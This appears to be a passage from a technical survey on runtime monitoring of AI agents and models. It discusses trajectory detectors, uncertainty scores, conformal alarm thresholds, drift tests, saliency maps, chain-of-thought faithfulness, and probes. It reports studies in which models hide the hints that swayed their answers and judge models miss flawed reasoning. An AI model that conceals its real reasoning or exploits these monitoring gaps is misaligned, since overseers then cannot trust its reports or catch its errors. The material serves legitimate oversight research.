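### A wrong run made of familiar parts

TraceAegis checks both the order of an agent's tool calls and whether their contents make sense together. For example, an agent in a clinic may call its tools in a familiar order but send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The complaint and the department are each common, so the error shows only when they are compared.

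An agent can also fail by repeating a familiar step. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the agent calls the payment tool, and the tool returns a timeout message although the payment went through. The agent tries again and pays the customer twice. Refund requests and timeouts are both routine, so a detector that scored each input separately would flag neither. A monitor could catch the error only by keeping a history of the agent's calls and checking it for two refunds on the same order.

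### What a monitor can read

**Embeddings.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A monitor can embed each input and tool result and measure its distance from the inputs and results in approved runs, using the nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis scores described earlier. This extends ordinary OOD detection to text, but it scores each item separately.

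Averaging the embeddings of all the steps gives one list of numbers for the whole run. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, tried this with three standard detectors. None achieved an F1 score above 0.69, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Averaging over an agent's steps makes a single abnormal step harder to detect. If one step in twenty lies 10 units from its normal position, the average moves by only half a unit. Averaging also discards the order of the steps.

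**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. For a turn with $L$ tokens, a common confidence score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

$$s = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether this score and several related scores could predict which runs would fail. They ran five models on four sets of tool-use tasks: one general benchmark and three simulated customer-service desks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

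The results depended heavily on the rule for combining turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging one score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the rule for combining steps can matter more than the method of measuring uncertainty. A deployer would need labelled runs from the same model and task to choose a rule.

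**Disagreement between repeated runs.** An agent that is unsure what to do may act differently when it repeats a task. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times with some randomness and compared the results. One of their scores is the overlap between the sets of actions in two runs:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one run uses search, refund and email and the other uses only search and refund, the overlap is two-thirds. For another score, a separate language model judges whether the two runs reached the same outcome.

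| What the monitor reads | Extra work per task | Mean of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs and a small language model | 0.60 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes | Three runs and three model calls | 0.69 |

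These averages are optimistic because they use the best variant of each method for each model and task set. Token probabilities benefited most from this choice because they had about a dozen variants, while agreement between outcomes had only one.

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34.

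Repeating a task is also a problem outside a simulation, because repeating a real refund would pay the customer twice. A live monitor could instead sample several versions of the agent's next action from the model without carrying them out. When Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one model on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59. They also computed all the scores in the table after the agent's last action, so the results don't show that a monitor could have stopped a failing run in time.

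### How uncertainty carries across steps

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a monitor should estimate uncertainty over the whole run, not only the final answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show why multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong estimate for the run, even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

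Multiplying the confidences of an agent's steps can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose a run needs two steps to succeed, and both succeed when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is correct for each step, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the run always fails.

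For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when all the earlier steps had succeeded. After the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates therefore underestimated the chance that every step had succeeded. If multiplying a monitor's step confidences gives an estimate that is far too high, positive dependence can't be the reason, and the confidences are probably wrong.

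An exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities instead:

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t)$$

$R$ is the chance that the run succeeds, and $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails if every earlier step succeeded. Estimating $\lambda_t$ late in a run takes a lot of data. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, only about 77 of 1,000 labelled runs get through 50 steps without an error.

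These formulas also assume that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. Lin and colleagues therefore prefer to compare estimates made at fixed checkpoints directly with the final outcome. The comparison should treat each checkpoint separately. For example, a monitor might always estimate a 70% chance of success, when the true figure is 80% early in the run and 60% later. If equal numbers of early and late estimates were pooled, the monitor would look perfectly calibrated even though it was overconfident near the end. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

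Other methods try to carry uncertainty forward from step to step. *UProp* (2025) models each decision as dependent on earlier ones and separates new uncertainty from inherited uncertainty. Bouchard and Chauhan tested simplified versions of a related method, SAUP, on the customer-service tasks. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.43, while using only the last turn's token probabilities gave 0.53. This isn't a fair test of the original SAUP, which uses information that these benchmarks lack, but it shows that a more complex method can do worse than a simple one.

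### Models that read the whole run

Advani's Trajectory Guard is a small neural network that reads the steps in order. It learned from 5,752 sound runs and performs two checks:

- It compares a summary of the run with a summary of the task, to catch plans that don't fit the request.
- It tries to rebuild the sequence of steps from its summary, to catch plans with an unusual structure.

To create faulty runs for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into sound runs. In a telecom task about roaming charges, for example, GPT-5 added a search for new applications to download. Trajectory Guard's F1 scores on two roughly balanced test sets were 0.88 and 0.94. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

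Advani also asked general language models to judge the same runs. Gemini Flash 1.5 had a combined F1 score of 0.95, compared with Trajectory Guard's 0.92, but was slower, at about 600 milliseconds. The speed comparison mixes different hardware and remote services. Either delay might be acceptable for an agent whose steps each take several seconds.

The F1 scores come from test sets in which nearly half the runs were faulty. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on those sets imply that it caught 91% of faulty runs and flagged about 5% of sound ones. At those rates, if 2% of 10,000 runs were faulty, it would catch 182 of the 200 faulty runs and raise nearly 500 false alarms. Its F1 also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, and many agents take far more steps than that.

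A monitor that also finds the faulty step would let the agent return to the point just before it, instead of starting again. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to do both. They created its training and test data as follows:

1. Take a good run from an existing collection and choose a step, preferably near the middle.
2. Insert an error there, such as a false conclusion, a wrong tool, a pointless loop or a decision to continue after the task is finished.
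3. Have a strong language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had made that error.
4. Record the chosen step as the location of the error, and pair the altered run with the original.

The resulting 63,484 runs covered mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. TrajAD achieved a macro-F1 (the average F1 for sound and faulty runs) of 81.8% on held-out runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error 53.8% of the time. None of the four untrained models exceeded 10% on this measure.

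A second version was trained without any physical tasks and then tested on them. It detected faulty runs almost as well as a model trained on every domain (83.1% against 83.8%), but it located the error less often (38.3% against 52.5%). An agent that rolls back to the wrong step may keep the error or discard sound work, so detection is currently more useful than localisation.

The paper concludes that larger models don't solve the problem, but its evidence covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Much larger general models might do better at both tasks.

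### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

Both monitors might rely on signs of the editing process. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote the end of each faulty run, while the sound run kept its original ending, so a monitor could learn to recognise the change of writer. The good result on physical tasks doesn't rule this out, because the same process produced the faulty runs in every domain.

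The position of the errors may also have been predictable. In preliminary tests, models named the right step about 71.5% of the time but often didn't identify what was wrong with it, so Liu and colleagues added the requirement for a matching description.

Trajectory Guard was trained only on sound runs, so it couldn't have learned to recognize GPT-5's writing style. But inserting steps makes a run longer, and the model already reconstructed long sound runs less accurately. Length alone could therefore have made some altered runs look suspicious.

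Advani's faults were all additions, but real agents also fail by leaving things out, such as skipping a check. After a real error, an agent may also give a convincing reason for every later step. People reviewed 500 of TrajAD's runs and agreed with more than 94% of the labels. They checked the type and location of each error, but not whether an agent would make it.

Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of runs, where it caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs. Neither collection included fault-free runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The larger collection is a security benchmark. Only the smaller one, which contains 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, directly concerns ordinary faults. A convincing test would use unedited runs from one deployed agent, with successes and failures in their natural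 proportions.

### Fifty checks on the same run

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one check can be very high for a run. If a monitor checks 50 steps and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

To hold the whole run to 5%, the rate for each step has to be

$$1 - 0.95^{1/50} \approx 0.1\%$$

Neighbouring steps often have similar scores, so false alarms tend to cluster, and fewer runs contain one than if the scores were independent. The operator can't rely on this effect without measuring it. A 0.1% limit is also as hard to set accurately for steps as for the sensor windows described earlier.

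**One threshold for the whole run.** Researchers who monitor robots avoid counting steps by working with each run's highest score. They use conformal prediction, a method of setting limits from past cases to hold a chosen error rate. With $n$ successful runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the procedure is:

1. Record the highest suspicion score in each run.
2. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest.
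3. Set the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the list.
4. Flag a new run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 successful runs and a false-alarm target of 5%, the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 maxima. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm, however many checks it contains. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a single threshold of this kind with a target of about 10%.

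A constant threshold can be too high for part of the run. If a robot's score normally peaks when it grasps an object, the threshold has to be above that peak, so the monitor misses a much smaller but abnormal rise at a time when the score is normally low. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore use thresholds that change during the run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does the same but omits the small-sample correction, the $n+1$ above, and so calls its false-alarm rate approximate.

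The guarantee requires new successful runs to come from the same conditions as the old ones. One of the robots in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* learned to handle only white and grey towels. It usually failed with a different towel but could succeed, and the 5% limit on false alarms wouldn't apply to those successes. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

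**Evidence that accumulates.** *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language-model agents. The method takes scores from any model that rates an agent's steps and sets a threshold using the highest value from each successful run. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest value in any of them. For a false-alarm rate below 1%, it needs at least 299 successful runs.

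They also replace the latest score with a ratio that uses all the scores so far:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

The ratio compares how likely these scores are in a failing run (the numerator) with how likely they are in a successful one (the denominator). If the ratio is exact, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a successful run, no matter how many times the monitor checks it.

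In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, and the classifier estimates from the scores so far that this run has a 30% chance of success. The ratio is $(0.7/0.3) \times (0.8/0.2) \approx 9$, which is below the threshold of 20. If the estimate falls to 15%, the ratio rises to about 23 and the monitor raises an alarm. The estimated ratio may be wrong, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from past runs instead of using 20.

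They report better control of false alarms and more detected failures than the alternatives across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The lost accuracy might outweigh the saved computation where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Slow drift

Small changes can persist for weeks without pushing any run over its threshold. Industrial statistics already has a simple tool for detecting them, the cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 mainly concerned how behaviour changes over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general, though this count doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

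Let $z_t$ be a measurement from run $t$, such as the number of retries, expressed as standard deviations above its normal average. The test starts at $C_0 = 0$ and updates a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary variation, and resetting negative totals to zero stops a long good period from hiding a later decline. Common choices are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

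If every run measures exactly one standard deviation above normal, the total grows by 0.5 each time and triggers an alarm at the eleventh run. For independent, normally distributed measurements, the test compares with a simple limit of three standard deviations as follows:

| Rule | Average runs between false alarms | Average runs to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any run above 3 | About 740 | About 44 |
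| Cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ | About 930 | About 10 |

The cumulative sum is slower to catch one extreme run, so a monitor can use both rules. The value of $k$ determines which changes matter, because a lasting rise smaller than $k$ doesn't build up steadily in the sum. The normal average also has to stay fixed during the test. If the deployer keeps recalculating it from recent runs, it gradually shifts to match a slow decline.

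A drift alarm doesn't show what caused the drift. An agent may retry more often because its model is getting worse, an outside service has slowed down or requests have become harder. If the requests are harder, there may be nothing to repair.

### When defects in the system hide errors in the task

Many agents are deployed with faults in the software that connects their parts. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) examines what monitors can detect in such agents. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, which has published a white paper on agent reliability and repair, so they likely have a commercial interest in their advice to deploy monitoring early.

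They generated accounting documents for 120 fictional companies and had an AI system audit them. For 100 companies, the system processed one clean set of documents and one with a single inserted error, such as a wrong total or an inconsistent supplier name. For the other 20, it processed only a clean set, for a total of 220 runs.

The system had two known defects but reported no errors in any run. It read every document with a template meant for invoices, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare.

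The monitors produced 10,453 findings, but their pattern did not distinguish clean documents from faulty ones. Boston and colleagues conclude that the defects masked the inserted errors. They limit this conclusion to defects that affect every document the same way, and expect a fault that appears only on some inputs to hide less.

Another possible explanation is that a wrong total doesn't change anything the monitors measured, even in a healthy system. They measured how the system worked, including the completeness of the extracted data and the time each stage took. Boston and colleagues didn't repair the defects and repeat the test, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

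Some monitors compared each document with the others in its run, typically about ten. In a group of ten, no value can lie more than three standard deviations from the average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. A timing monitor with a threshold of three could therefore never fire on a group of that size, and the totals include no findings from it. For comparisons between runs, the researchers avoided this problem by leaving the tested run out of the average.

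They sorted the findings with four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard:

| Level | Meaning | Intended response | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop and escalate immediately | 0 |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them | 243 |
| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | Periodic sampling | 10,210 |
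| L4, negligible | Little effect | Automatic handling | 0 |

People would have to investigate only the 243 critical findings, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of these came from a mistake in the test setup, which counted hidden files as missing documents. The other 23 all came from a monitor that compared how complete the extraction was across runs.

The reduction is also weak evidence that the triage prioritized the right findings, because the designers had assigned severity levels to the monitors in advance. They rated the findings caused by the invoice template as marginal, and all of these went to automatic tracking without human review. An operator who read only the critical findings would have received 220 reports about hidden files, 23 about incomplete extraction and none that identified the template as the fault.

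## Showing the operator how the agent reached its output

After a novelty alert, the operator needs evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong. Bayes' rule puts a number on this:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{right})}$$

An explanation or warning sign helps the operator judge whether an output is right only if it appears at different rates with right and wrong outputs. Suppose the agent is wrong on 20% of alerts. If a fluent explanation accompanies 95% of its right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones, reading one lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 19%. If a warning sign appears with 5% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, seeing it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 75%.

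Because the report follows a novelty alert, these percentages have to hold for unfamiliar inputs. Few of the experiments below measured them there.

An agent can have too many parameters for an operator to make sense of them. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with 671 billion parameters. They discuss several techniques that reduce a model's workings to something a person might read.

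### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. The simplest version uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $S$ is the score of the chosen class. If $S = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the gradient is (3, 0.1), and the map marks the first pixel as thirty times as important as the second.

The gradient can miss an important input once the score has levelled off. Take $S = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. A small change in $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero, yet removing the input altogether would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline $r$, such as a black image:

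$$(x - r) \int_0^1 g\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\, dt$$

where $g$ is the gradient at each point on the path. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels.

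| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a small change in each pixel | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Measures the effect of the last convolutional layer's features, which gives a coarse map | Changes substantially |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients along a path from a baseline | Positive and negative values get scrambled, but the picture still looks similar |
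| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Hardly changes |

Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. An operator using guided backpropagation would see a neat outline of a bird whether or not the network could recognise birds.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of producing different saliency maps for trained and random models, so Flehmig and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe saliency maps in general as similar for both. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores very well on them, because two maps of noise have no pattern in common.

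Failing the randomisation test isn't conclusive either. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the explanation should still show the lake as unimportant after the layers above are randomised. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output. By this standard, guided backpropagation identified the important parts better than plain or integrated gradients did.

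**Maps of wrong or unfamiliar cases.** *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that are closer to the operator's problem. One compared a network that had learned the correct label for a training image with a network that had learned the wrong label for it. The two networks' maps of the image were similar, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means identical.

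In the other, they gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on ImageNet photographs and compared its maps with those of a network trained on clothing. For integrated gradients, the similarity was 0.67, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated. The map of an unfamiliar input can therefore look reasonable even when the network is using the image differently from a network trained on such inputs.

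Maps did reveal one kind of fault by highlighting the background when a classifier relied on it. The researchers had trained this classifier on birds shown only against the sky and dogs shown only in a bamboo forest, so it learned to tell sky from bamboo. However, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that explanations work much less well when nobody suspects the misleading signal beforehand. After a novelty alert, the operator usually won't know what to suspect.

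Explanation maps can still miss the right object on newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested whether maps point to the right object. Eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, an older design, but plain and integrated gradients scored only 0.58 to 0.67 on several transformer designs. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently produce better maps. Even a map that highlights the right object is weak evidence that the output is correct, because a classifier can base its output on the dog in an image and still name the wrong breed.

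### Chain of thought

The obvious way to show an operator how a language-model agent reached its output is to display its chain of thought. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems present chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

Whether it explains anything depends on its faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what actually produced the output. Nobody can read the true cause of an answer directly, so researchers plant one:

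1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

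Where an operator looks matters even more. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an operator who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences.

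The percentages are approximate because they depend on how the cases are scored. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a reasoning text that leaves out a hint can be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it may still reflect much of the model's reasoning. In their hint test of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed. When they replaced each failed text with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer in those cases.

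They also sampled many texts per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint. With $n$ samples, of which $c$ mention it, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% at $k = 16$ in one model. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign of incompleteness. But 16 texts would also reach that level if each had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and an operator who read only one text would then miss the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more texts made little difference.

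**When the model has to write its reasoning down.** METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a stronger defence of the chain of thought. The hints usually used to test faithfulness are so easy that a model can use them without writing anything. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to work through it in text, and the important steps should appear there.

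To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. One clue, in a note about a code change, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR used 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how often each model could work out a clue without written reasoning.

METR counted a text as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step needed to work it out. A model's text could therefore count as faithful even if it claimed that the numbers came to the model in a dream, as long as it included the arithmetic. When the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful texts in 21,272 runs.

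A separate model then judged from the reasoning whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the first model didn't need to write about it.

Two features of the experiment may make these results look better than they should. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make models use them, and that prompt could also have made the models mention the clues more often. And if only 2% of runs used a clue, the detector's error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one.

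The contrast between simple and complex hints also appears in newer models. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared how often models followed a hint without disclosing it and how often they chose the same option without a hint. The difference for simple hints ranged from 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b to 38 in GPT-5.5, while the difference for complex hints was close to zero.

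When an agent has to work through a long diagnosis, the operator is likely to find the main steps in its written reasoning. But the agent can misread a label without any written reasoning, so the text may contain no trace of that mistake.

Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Meek and colleagues, whom Young cites, found that it varies sharply between model families.

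Even a perfectly faithful account of the agent's reasoning helps only if the reader can recognise a mistake in it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three models look for security flaws in code. A jury of three other language models then judged each analysis with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, which is far more than an operator would have.

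For the main model, the jury gave the right verdict (correct, partially correct or incorrect) in 42% of cases, while always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53%. Across the three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, a model argued fluently and specifically that hidden null characters would make a program set aside too little memory for some text, causing an overflow. The jury accepted this unanimously. But the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen.

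Two human reviewers agreed moderately on one model's analyses, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with about 0.15 between the jury and either reviewer. The second reviewer was a security expert, and an operator may not have comparable expertise in the agent's task.

### Features inside the model

Another approach is to examine the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works, instead of relying on the agent's own account. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but a particular combination of many numbers, called a direction, sometimes does. In an example from Flehmig and colleagues, activations for "Eiffel Tower" would line up with a direction for Paris, while activations for "Big Ben" would not.

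**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns thousands or millions of such directions $d_j$ and rewrites each activation $z$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$z \approx \hat{z} = x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_n d_n$$

Training minimises the error of this copy plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients,

$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

so most coefficients end up at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and give it a name. A report could list the named features that were active when the agent made its decision.

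A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations is incomplete, and the missing part could contain the cause of an error. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through one in 2024, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

The feature names are also open to doubt. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. By automated measures, the resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature can therefore seem meaningful without reflecting anything the model has learned, which resembles the problem with guided backpropagation.

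Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, replaces parts of a language model with a more interpretable substitute and draws a graph of how features influence one another on a single prompt. A list of features does not show these influences.

The method can expose an unfaithful explanation. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the graph estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard school procedure of carrying the one.

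Anthropic's researchers said their circuit-tracing graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Reading a graph took them hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Circuit tracing may help engineers investigate a failure afterwards, but it is too slow for an operator who has minutes to decide.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a study of which internal representations a model can put into words. This matters to an operator because anything an agent cannot put into words will be missing from its chain of thought, even if the rest is faithful.

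### Probes and their thresholds

A probe looks for one chosen property in the activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs labelled examples, and it produces one score. One version comes from representation engineering, which Flehmig and colleagues describe as a way to read and control a model's internal representations:

1. Collect contrasting examples, such as steps that the agent got right and steps that it got wrong.
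2. Record the activations $h$ at one layer for each example.
3. Average each group and subtract, which gives the direction $v = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}$.
4. Project each new activation onto that direction to get a score: $s = v \cdot h \,/\, \lVert v \rVert$.
5. Choose a threshold using examples that played no part in step 3, and flag any higher score.

Suppose a network has only two activations, which average (1, 2) on right steps and (4, 6) on wrong steps. Then $v$ = (3, 4), with length 5. The two averages score 2.2 and 7.2, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.7. A new step with activations (3, 5) scores 5.8, so the probe flags it.

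The contrasting examples determine what the probe measures. Flehmig and colleagues give reliable and unreliable inputs as an example. If the unreliable inputs are also longer or more unusual, the probe may detect length or novelty rather than reliability, and the operator already has a detector for novelty.

Li, Ma and colleagues trained probes on the code-analysis models to detect whether the written reasoning contained certain steps, such as following the flow of data. The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. The probes' scores therefore show only that the activations contained information from the text the network was reading, not that the reasoning produced the answer.

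The researchers then removed the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" from the activations, which changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. The direction seems to have some influence on the answer, though the margin is small. The probes also detected only whether a step was present, not whether it was correct.

**Unfamiliar data.** A probe that works on familiar examples can fail on new ones. Suppose a new document format adds (3, 1) to all activations in the made-up network without affecting whether the agent is right. An average right step then has activations (4, 3) and scores 4.8, so the probe flags it. If the format subtracts (3, 1) instead, an average wrong step scores 4.6 and the probe doesn't flag it.

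Results with real models are mixed. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect language models' errors and found that a probe trained on one dataset of questions was poor at detecting errors on others. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests. Simple linear probes remained accurate on unfamiliar kinds of request, but probes that used sparse-autoencoder features did noticeably worse on them.

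Harmful requests may have more in common than errors do. A misread date and a wrong chemical formula are both errors, but there is no obvious reason for them to produce similar activations in the network. A deployer would therefore have to test an error probe on kinds of task missing from the probe's training data.

### A landing system that checks for the features it needs

A monitor can also check that the model has detected the features its task requires. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues built such a monitor for a network that locates the corners of a runway in images from an approaching aircraft (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, May 2026). The monitor rejects the network's output if too few of the relevant features are active. They call an image that fails this check out-of-model-scope, though Guérin and colleagues use that term for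 any input that leads to a wrong output.

The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes 384 numbers for each patch. The monitor works as follows:

1. Find 512 directions, called atoms, such that a sum of about eight of them closely reproduces the numbers for any patch. This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with an older algorithm.
2. Sort the atoms into content, such as runway edges and markings, and style, such as the colours of a particular satellite map.
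3. For a new image, combine the patches, giving the most weight to those that the network used to locate the corners, and list the active atoms.
4. Calculate from this list the probability that the image contains what the network needs.

The sorting relies on the four sources of the images: a flight simulator, Google Earth and two other satellite services. An atom that responds to runways should be active about equally often in all four. The researchers measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the four activation rates divided by their average. Rates of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% give a coefficient of about 0.07, while rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40% give one of about 1.7. The half of the atoms with the lower coefficients count as content.

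The final step is a logistic regression with two restrictions:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j} \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

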